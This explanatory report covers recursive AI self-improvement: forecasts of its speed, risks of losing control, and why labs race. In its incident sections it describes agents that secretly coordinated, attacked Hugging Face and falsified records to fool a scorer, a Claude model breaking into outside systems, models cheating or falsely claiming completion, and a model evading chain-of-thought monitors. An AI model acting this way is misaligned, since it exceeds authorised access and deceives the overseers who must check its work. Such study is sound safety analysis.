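In a 2025 pilot study, METR asked forecasters and experts how likely the growth rate of AI progress was to triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, gave 8%, and experts gave 20%. A doubled pace at one company is well short of a tripled pace, so it doesn't prove these forecasts wrong. But if METR is right about the doubling, it came within about a year of the study, so 8% now looks low.

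In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled what would happen after full automation. Their model has three main inputs: how much automation speeds up software progress at first, the returns to research effort ($r$), and how far software can improve. They chose a plausible range for each and ran the model many times with values drawn from those ranges.

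They estimated a probability of about 60% that software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about 20% that it would produce more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall pace, which includes the gains from more compute. That leaves about a 40% chance that full automation brings less than three years of progress in any one year, so both authors take an explosion seriously but think a much milder outcome is quite likely.

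How long a fast explosion could last depends largely on how efficient algorithms can become. Nobody knows that limit, and there is very little evidence about it. If current algorithms are already close to it, even a very fast explosion would end soon.

Other forecasts of speed also depend on judgement. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* says it relies on judgement because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* gave median times from full coding automation to superintelligence of about one year (Kokotajlo) and two years (Lifland). Cotra thinks superintelligence could come within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, but she calls this a naive extrapolation. Davidson's simple model also gives about a year, but it assumes that a software-driven explosion happens.

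### How have earlier forecasts fared?

The most detailed forecast to check is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The forecasters thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of them described the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", so they expected reality to be somewhat slower. Many readers nevertheless took 2027 as their prediction.

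When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026, after more data came in. The scenario predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion predicted.

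The uplift from AI was much further behind. A critic at Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, pointed out that it had reached only 17% of the predicted level by the graders' own estimate, and that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. By November, after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues put AI's effect on the pace of progress five months ahead of the scenario. The two measures differ slightly, but such a large swing in nine months suggests that AI's contribution rose very quickly, that forecasters still measure it badly, or both. Poor measurement certainly contributed, since uplift had looked so far behind mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of where it stood in early 2025.

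Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. While he and his co-authors were writing the scenario, his median date for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028. By early 2026 he expected full coding automation in 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought his median for an Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November he moved his forecast for a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), to 2027. His dates could easily move again, though it is sensible to change a forecast when new evidence arrives.

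Forecasts of sudden jumps have done worse than forecasts of steady growth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonably good arguments that models might complete eight-hour tasks by August 2025. By then, the length of tasks models could complete, as measured by METR, was growing about 50% faster than its historical rate, but there had been no large jump. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about half a year later.

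## What could go wrong if AI systems built their successors without limits?

People could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, which Chan and colleagues think could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction. They also say that even if every AI system did what its operators wanted, new threats could appear faster than society can build defences, and one company or state could get so far ahead that nobody could restrain it.

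Advanced AI might bring any of these dangers even if it arrived slowly. Handing AI research to AI systems would make the dangers worse by taking people out of the work, even if progress didn't speed up. An intelligence explosion would also leave less time to notice and fix problems.

Experts disagree widely about how alarming this is. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the non-profit Future of Life Institute, calls fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, replies that people have for years used models to help build the next ones, and that attempts to have AI improve AI have brought minor gains and no big creative leaps. Thickstun's argument is about how likely a runaway process is, and it offers little reassurance about what would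 happen if one began.

### How people could lose control

At Anthropic, people already can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. As agents take on more of the research, people will see less of it. Chan and colleagues warn that people could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. A researcher who hasn't diagnosed a failed training run in years will struggle to tell whether an agent's diagnosis is right. This loss can happen without anyone choosing it, because checking a result takes longer than accepting it.

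An AI agent that writes the next model's training data, builds its tests and interprets the results would have many chances to pass on its own faults, deliberately or not. Anthropic's Favaro and Clark fear that the rare misalignment in today's models could become more common and harder to understand with each generation, until people lost control.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how small risks could add up. Suppose each new model has a 98% chance of being sound (free of serious misalignment) if the model before it was sound, and nobody corrects failures. The chance that 20 generations in a row are sound is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. If checks catch and repair half the failures, the risk falls to 1% per generation, and the chance rises to $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. The result also depends heavily on whether the risk changes from one generation to the next.

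| Illustrative assumption | Chance that all 20 generations are sound |
|---|---|
| 2% risk per generation, no corrections | 67% |
| The same, but checks catch half the failures | 82% |
| Risk starts at 2% and grows by a tenth each generation, no corrections | 30% |
| Risk starts at 2% and shrinks by a tenth each generation, no corrections | 84% |

The risk might grow because people understand each model less well than the last, or shrink because better models do better safety research. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, or whether 2% is close to the right starting point. An unsound model doesn't necessarily lead to catastrophe, since a lab may notice the problem later and go back to an earlier model.

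The chance over twenty generations is 67% whether they take five years, at three months each, or a little over a year, at three weeks each. Speed changes this figure only if it raises the risk per generation, as it probably would if labs had less time to test each model.

The calculation also assumes that each generation's result is independent of the others, which can overstate the risk. For example, if a lab's training method either works every time or never works, and there is a 98% chance that it works, then the chance that all 20 generations are sound is 98%, not 67%.

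The assumption of independence is too optimistic for checks. Suppose a fault slips past the first check and five later generations inherit it. If each later check had an independent 50% chance of catching the fault, the chance that all five would miss it is only about 3%. But if the checks share a blind spot, the later ones will miss the fault for the same reason the first did. The lab will then have a long record of passed tests and probably be more confident than it was at the start.

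In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give several reasons to expect shared blind spots. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They examine a common plan for making very advanced AI safe, in which people first confirm that one generation of agents isn't secretly pursuing its own aims. Those agents then help produce the evidence that the next generation is safe, that generation does the same for its successor, and people gradually hand over more of the work. The plan fails if an early agent sabotages the research, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that it could also fail without any sabotage.

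They begin by distinguishing between making AI more capable and making it safe. A researcher who wants a higher benchmark score can train a model, check its score and try again. Nobody can safely measure alignment this way, because the direct test would be to give a model the power to do serious harm and see what it did. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how well the results apply to the real system. People are often bad at such judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travels through an invisible aether, though they had no good evidence for it. Experiment and a better theory eventually corrected them, but a lab that wrongly judges an advanced model to be safe may not get the chance to correct its mistake.

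Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to spot, partly because labs train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones people tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. And agents that share the same weights and training data are likely to be wrong about the same things. Three tests that each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time will all miss it only 0.1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they fail for the same reason.

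The claim that agents' errors are harder to catch than people's still rests mostly on argument. There is better evidence that models misrepresent their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. People can currently catch most such errors.

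### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test. Each had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

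The incident began with agents whose tasks were impossible because of faults in the test. They soon worked out how to produce the codes without doing the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up this check. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They also looked for ways to falsify the records. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified entries, all of them minor.

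The agents were well organised. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked their own tasks in experiments to get information for the group. Many joined the attack even though they recognised that it went beyond what OpenAI had asked them to do.

METR describes these agents as trying to pass a test, with no sign of a larger plan, and none of them was building a successor. But automated AI research also consists largely of agents working towards a score, and labs rely on tests to decide whether a new model is safe. Agents that go this far to fool one scorer might go as far to fool a safety test.

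METR's account has gaps. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI to examine more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the activity. The exact counts could therefore be somewhat off, but the main events are hard to doubt because the messages from the agents under investigation survive.

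Amodei gives the incident and the recent acceleration of AI research as his two reasons to slow down. The incident did little economic harm, but he worries that by some time between March and September 2027, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is his personal judgement and is not based on a published model.

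In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases, between January and July 2026 at the latest, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used what it gained from one of them to get into a security company's database.

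Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic revised this view after replaying parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concludes that the model was reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

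These cases were less worrying than OpenAI's in some respects. Each involved a single copy of Claude, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide its actions and no aim beyond the exercise. But Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. One type of automated monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

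In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This is real progress over one generation, but 30% is still high. The improvement was also measured in a simulation, and the newer models always correctly identified it as one before doing harm.

### Newer models are harder to oversee

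A model can behave better and still be harder to oversee. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports both changes. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

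When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes complete sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to hide, so they show ability rather than inclination. But if a model reveals less in its reasoning, some of the fall in flags could come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer sees. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favour Astra, so missed misbehaviour probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

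Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes a tradeoff in which models become safer but harder to inspect. For a lab that wants to automate research, being able to inspect a model may matter more, because the lab can keep a badly behaved model away from its successor's training only if it can detect the bad behavior.

### Can a fault pass from one model to the next?

Labs increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. Cloud and colleagues found that this can pass on a trait even when the text is unrelated to it, an effect they call subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal and ask it to continue lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers may start to prefer the same animal.

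Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested how long a trait lasts as it passes from one model to the next. They trained a small open model to prefer owls, had it produce number sequences, and kept only the answers made up entirely of digits, spaces and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on these, used that copy to produce numbers for the next, and continued for ten generations. When asked to choose an animal, the teachers trained to prefer owls named the owl every time. The first generation of students did so 55.6% of the time and the tenth 21.1%, while the original model never did in 300 attempts.

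A model could also keep the trait without showing it in its answers. When Vo and colleagues removed the model's default instructions, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but they still found traces of the preference in its internal activity on every question. A lab that checked only its models' answers could have concluded that the trait was gone.

Reading the training data wouldn't necessarily help either. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal to paraphrase ordinary text. Student models trained on the paraphrases became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal, and there was an effect even when the text expressed dislike of it. They note that earlier work had transmitted misaligned behaviour in a similar way.

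These results have limits. Vo and colleagues used a small model and a harmless trait, and they chose two of their three starting models because an unusually large share of the output passed the filter. Transmission through numbers also seems to require a teacher and student that began as the same model or behave very similarly. That condition fits repeated post-training of one model better than pretraining a new model from scratch.

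*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) goes further and argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of the model's main weights. According to Vo and colleagues' summary, the effect disappeared in that study when the researchers trained all the weights. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, using the company's own training service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service works, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA could explain those results.

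The owl preference also faded by about a tenth per generation after the first step, whereas Favaro and Clark fear faults that grow. But the experiment did not reward models for liking owls. A habit of cheating on tests could grow, because training might reward the cheating each time it raised a score. Anthropic looked for something like this in its own models and found that the kind of biased reasoning seen in Mythos 5 did not become more common during training. So there is evidence that a trait can persist unseen through many generations, but not yet that a dangerous trait would get stronger.

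### Could AI systems do the safety research?

The most important reply to these worries is that AI could also speed up alignment research. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that making superintelligence safe may take an enormous amount of difficult work, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. If labs could safely build AI systems that matched the best human alignment researchers, those systems could do this work at least as well as people alone would have, and much faster.

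*Alignment is not solved* argues that AI wouldn't need good research judgement to speed up research, because people would get far more done even if it took over only the engineering. Agents could also make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments until the results were trustworthy.

Anthropic has since tested something close to this by having Claude look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, such as deception, flattery and violations of privacy. Claude searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it, tested the result and tried again. It closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. The methods also worked on tests that Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

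For deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, and six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. The comparison is uneven because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing the results, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in a single run.

Another part of the study is more relevant to self-improvement, because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that used only about 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

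This is encouraging, but it covers the part of the problem that Bowkis and colleagues consider easy. Claude had to improve a score that someone else had chosen as a measure of safety. Anthropic says that some failures may be too rare or too new for any benchmark to measure, and it didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. A monitor also caught the research agents trying to cheat in only 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4%), but it worked well partly because the agents tended to reveal the cheating in their reasoning, which newer models may not do.

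If labs automate both capabilities and alignment research, capabilities research will probably speed up more, because its results are easier to check. AI-assisted alignment research would then help most if labs gave it a large share of their AI workers and waited for its results before training the next model. A lab that let AI systems build their successors without limits would not reliably do either.

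Another reply, which Favaro and Clark suggest, is that models that couldn't solve the alignment problem might be wise enough to halt development. Even a misaligned model could have a reason to hesitate, since its successor might not share its aims. But it might instead try to give the successor its own aims, which would be worse.

Current models stop themselves only some of the time. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped immediately after identifying that it was attacking real systems, but when Anthropic replayed the episode, the model continued the attack in most runs. Relying on a model's restraint would be unwise when its judgement is in doubt, and a lab under pressure could also ignore the model's advice.

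### Threats that outrun defences

Even if AI models did only what their users asked, an intelligence explosion would bring forward the dangers of advanced AI, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and job disruption. People would have less time to prepare for these dangers and to agree that some technologies should not exist.

Chan and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on whether AI speeds up defences as much as threats. It might in cybersecurity, because both sides work mostly with software. In biology, AI could help to design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one recipient at a time.

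Part of the danger comes from speed, since the same AI tools would do less harm if they arrived over a decade instead of a year. If a new vaccine takes a year to produce and distribute, for example, the AI tools available to an attacker gain a year of progress in that time at the present pace. If AI progress were ten times as fast, they would gain what now takes ten years, and the vaccine would still take almost as long as before.

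The order of discoveries matters too. A model that can help design a pathogen might arrive before anyone has built adequate safeguards against misuse. This might still happen at a slower pace, but governments and labs would be more likely to anticipate it.

Even in cybersecurity, defenders depend on people and organisations. Favaro and Clark report that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic-led effort, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. They say the bottleneck for defenders is now how fast organisations can repair flaws, rather than finding them. Slow repairs help attackers, who need only one unrepaired flaw.

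Physical limits would slow the threats as well. Chan and colleagues note that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because scientists would still have to run experiments, build supply chains for unusual materials and comply with regulations. The acceleration might also stay narrow, which Cunningham and colleagues consider more likely in the near term. Society might then have years to respond after AI research took off.

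This is a strong reply to fears that the whole economy would change within months, because new industries need factories. It is weaker for threats that need little physical work, such as cyberattacks, which take only computers. Physical limits also slow many defences, such as vaccines, and political limits slow them further. Favaro and Clark note that more intelligence doesn't let a country hold an election sooner than its constitution allows. If a legislature took two years to pass a law, the law would address AI systems that were already far out of date.

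### A decisive lead

Most checks on power depend on no one being able to vastly outperform everyone else. Courts can restrain a government, and rival states can deter each other, because each side understands roughly what the others can do and can respond. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could remove these checks. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, most plausibly in cyberspace.

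Whether a lead grows depends on $r$, the returns to research effort. In the simple model used earlier, algorithms start out tripling in efficiency each year, so a lab three months ahead of an otherwise identical rival starts with algorithms about 1.3 times as efficient. If $r$ is 1.5, the leader's algorithms are about seven times as efficient as the rival's by the time the leader's efficiency has risen 1,000-fold, even though the rival is still only three months behind. If $r$ is 0.7, the advantage has almost disappeared by that point.

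A sevenfold efficiency advantage lets the leader run seven times as many AI workers on the same chips. A rival with seven times as many chips could match that, so an early lead in algorithms wouldn't necessarily be decisive. The lead would be much more dangerous if the leader also had the most chips, or if the added efficiency produced a model that could do things the rival's model couldn't.

Faster AI progress could give one lab a decisive advantage, though the usual reply is that rivals catch up quickly. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. At the present pace, this makes it hard for anyone to keep a decisive advantage. But if progress became ten times as fast and the delay stayed at four months, the gap would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. The delay might also grow if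 labs stopped releasing their best models, because rivals would find it harder to learn from models they couldn't use.

A state that expects to fall permanently behind may want to act before that happens, because an attack or a threat that would work today may be useless once the leader is far ahead. The leader can see this too, and has reason to hide its progress or to hurry. Secrecy then makes the rival more likely to assume the worst. A false alarm could also start a conflict, even if an intelligence explosion is impossible, because a government only has to believe that one is about to give its rival a decisive lead.

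Power could also become more concentrated within a country. Someone with secret or privileged access to the best AI could use it to manipulate key decision-makers. Chan and colleagues worry that, in the longer run, automating government work would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs. Officials and soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup, but AI systems that replaced them might not. Favaro and Clark imagine organisations of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or more, and warn that governments could use the same abilities to watch whole populations.

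These dangers inside a country would mostly exist however fast AI progressed. Fast progress makes them harder to handle, because courts, voters and legislatures might not learn what had happened until it was too late to reverse it. AI could make the world more stable if it helped defenders more than attackers. Wide access to AI would help preserve the balance of power, but it would also give dangerous abilities to people who want to misuse them.

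### What would delay cost?

Holding back AI research would delay its benefits as well as its dangers. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other major technologies forward by years or decades. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He has personal reasons to want this soon, since his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If a cure arrives two years late, it can't help anyone who died of the disease in those two years.

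The harm from slowing AI research depends partly on the same physical limits that make fast progress seem less dangerous. Favaro and Clark point out that no amount of intelligence can immediately reveal what a drug does over decades of use. If clinical trials and factories determine how fast medicine advances, slowing AI research somewhat would delay few cures, and an intelligence explosion would bring fewer of them forward than its supporters hope. If AI could remove most of those limits, delay would do much more harm, but the dangers of fast progress would also arrive sooner.

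People would still benefit from existing models if progress at the frontier slowed. Favaro and Clark expect major changes even if AI never improved beyond its mid-2026 level, because most of the economy has barely begun to use it. A slowdown would affect only the additional benefits that more capable models could bring.

Delay also does little good unless someone uses the time. Amodei thinks it made little sense to call for a pause in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little about those dangers from them. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. The 2026 incidents support this view, since they exposed faults that Anthropic's pre-release tests had missed. It is much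 less certain that a year or two would be enough, because nobody yet has a reliable way to tell when a model can be trusted to build its successor.

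## Why would a company run automated researchers without limit?

A company would run automated researchers without limit because it would keep much of the gain, bear only part of the harm, and expect a rival to go ahead anyway. No frontier lab says it wants to do so, and several labs' leaders have said they would like the industry to slow down. But they have also made automated research central to their plans, and competition is one of the reasons they give.

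### What the company gains and who bears the harm

Good AI researchers are scarce. According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay from early 2026, labs offer the best ones packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Once a model can do their job, a lab can run as many copies of it as its chips allow, day and night, and upgrade them all at once when it has a better model.

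Epoch AI made a speculative estimate that OpenAI could have run about 7 million "digital workers" on its 2025 hardware, counting only tasks that AI could already do. The 90% interval was 400,000 to around 300 million. Even the low end is 40 times the number of people employed by all the frontier labs together, which was roughly 10,000. An hour of debugging cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer.

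A lead may also compound if the returns to research effort are above 1, so a company that believes in an intelligence explosion has reason to fear even a short delay.

The harm from an accident is different, because most of it would fall on other people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another year of unrestricted research is worth $50 billion to a company and brings a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, twice the company's gain. But the company can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss is $10 billion, and going ahead looks $40 billion better than stopping. If the accident would do $100 trillion of damage, the company's expected loss is still $10 billion. (The example leaves out what the research is worth to everyone else, which a company doesn't fully capture either.)

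### Research or customers?

A chip running an automated researcher can't also run an experiment or serve a paying customer. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if experiments are the bottleneck, a lab should run no AI researchers until they have better ideas than its best people. Labs evidently don't treat the choice as all-or-nothing, probably because agents also write and repair the code that experiments need. But the argument shows that a lab short of chips would limit its automated researchers for its own reasons.

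Research competes with customers for a lab's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and users in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Using press reports, Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on running models for customers, who brought in $4.5 billion. By June 2026, demand for AI output was growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A lab in that position gives up sales when it keeps chips for itself. Each of OpenAI's heaviest users of agents consumes more than $7,000 of inference a day, or about $1.8 million over a 250-day working year. This is a lot to spend on one employee's tools, but not compared with the pay labs offer their best researchers.

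Better models earn more from customers and also do more research, so it isn't obvious whether labs will shift toward serving customers or toward research. A lab that expected an intelligence explosion would have reason to favour research, since it could win customers back later with a much better model. Its investors would have to accept the lost revenue until then.

Chips are too valuable to leave idle, so a lab that restricts one kind of research will tend to do more of another. In August 2026, OpenAI put new security restrictions on Astra, its strongest model, and the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in one group of training workloads fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI reported that other models quickly took up about 85% of the lost computing power.

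Using a model internally also attracts less attention than releasing it. Outsiders know roughly what the company chooses to tell them until the release, when customers, journalists, independent testers and rival labs can all try the model and publish what they find. In early 2026, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded that policymakers had no reliable view of automated AI research and depended too much on voluntary disclosure, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*. A company with nothing to hide may still prefer to keep its best model internal, because doing so saves the cost of a launch, gives competitors less to learn from, and leaves more chips for research.

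### Declared plans

OpenAI has been the most open about its aims. In autumn 2025, The Decoder reported that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had presented a roadmap with a "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher, able to run its own projects, by March 2028. The date hasn't changed since, but the description has become more modest. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) still put an automated AI researcher first among the company's three goals in *Built for broad benefit*, but wrote that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of the research alongside people. By September OpenAI was describing a system that works under human supervision. It added that it doesn't yet know how to reach full RSI safely, and that rapid RSI isn't necessarily something it should pursue.

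In *An Alien Mind*, published the same day, Pachocki (2026) explains that OpenAI directs its research towards RSI because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He stresses that this doesn't make a great acceleration the right choice for the field as a whole, at least in the short term. He also thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. These positions are consistent, because a single company may feel forced to take a course that its leaders wouldn't choose for everyone.

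The strongest argument he sees for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular, because the answer to powerful AI becomes more powerful AI. A defender does need a strong model if somebody else is going to build a dangerous one anyway, so the argument is not entirely circular. But every lab can use it, and each lab's progress adds to the threat the others think they must defend against.

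Other companies have similar aims. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering, and that OpenAI hired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, to lead its work on recursive self-improvement. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left to start Discovery Loop. With money and computing power from Google, it plans to use its automated research system first on its own AI designs. Another start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. According to The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had begun to see "glimpses" of its systems improving themselves, though slowly. The start-ups complicate any agreement among the big labs, because automated research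 is their whole business.

### Investors and China

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that the largest labs now plan to spend tens to hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips, far more than their profits can pay for. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. To pay for this, a lab needs fast-growing revenue or new investors, and both are easier to find with a model that beats its rivals'. Investors well beyond the labs also have a stake. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

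Still, the pressure from investors is easy to exaggerate. Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's case that a lack of money is unlikely to stop frontier compute from growing in the near term. If investors are that willing to pay, a leading lab could probably slow down somewhat without running out of funds. The greater risk would be falling behind its competitors.

Rivalry with China gives companies a reason other than profit not to slow down. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The strength of this argument depends on how long a slowdown would last compared with the lead. If Chinese labs are several months behind, American labs could delay for a few weeks and stay ahead, but they might lose the lead if they delayed for a year. Even then they might keep it, because labs that learn by copying the leader would slow down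 too.

### One game or another

Suppose two labs each choose whether to hold back or to "deploy", which here means running automated researchers without limit. In each cell of the table, the first number is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A deploys** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B holds back, Lab A gets 4 by deploying and 3 by holding back. If Lab B deploys, Lab A gets 1 by deploying and 0 by holding back. So Lab A does better by deploying whatever Lab B does. Since Lab B reasons the same way, both deploy and get 1, when both could have had 3 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because even a lab certain that its rival will hold back does better by deploying.

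Now suppose deploying endangers the lab that does it so much that deploying alone is worth only 3, while holding back together is worth 4.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Lab A deploys** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Lab A's best choice now depends on what it expects from Lab B. If it thinks Lab B will hold back with probability $p$, holding back is worth $4p$ on average and deploying is worth $3p + (1-p)$, so holding back is better when $p$ is above one half. Mutual restraint and mutual deployment are both stable, because neither lab gains by changing course alone. Two labs that both prefer mutual restraint can still race if each suspects the other will deploy. If deploying alone were worth only 2, holding back would be better whenever $p$ was above one third.

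Which game the labs are playing depends largely on how much of the harm the deploying company expects to suffer itself and how long its lead could last. The first table fits better if the harm falls on outsiders and a lead is permanent. The second fits better if a runaway system would also ruin the company that made it, or if rivals could soon catch up. It also matters whether a lab can see its rival deploy and respond in time, since a secret head start is worth more than one that rivals immediately copy.

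The labs' statements are mixed. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Amodei agreed that he would prefer that. This fits the second table, though an executive gives up nothing by favouring a pause that nobody expects. But in June Anthropic's Favaro and Clark called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead. That sounds like the first table. Anthropic's position makes sense if secrecy turns the second game into the first, and Favaro and Clark do say they expect Anthropic would slow down only with verification.

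### What race models add

The best-known formal model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model and builds on it. In the model, each team has a random level of capability and chooses how much effort to put into safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level determines the probability that the world avoids disaster.

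If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can be careful only up to the point where the runner-up would rather cut its own safety and win than let the leader win. This gives the winner a safety level of

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1. Here $\Delta$ is the leader's advantage in capability and $e$ is the enmity between the teams. Enmity is 0 if a team is equally happy for a rival to win safely, and 1 if it thinks that would be as bad as a disaster. More teams make a close race more likely, so they reduce safety. With enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas give these risks:

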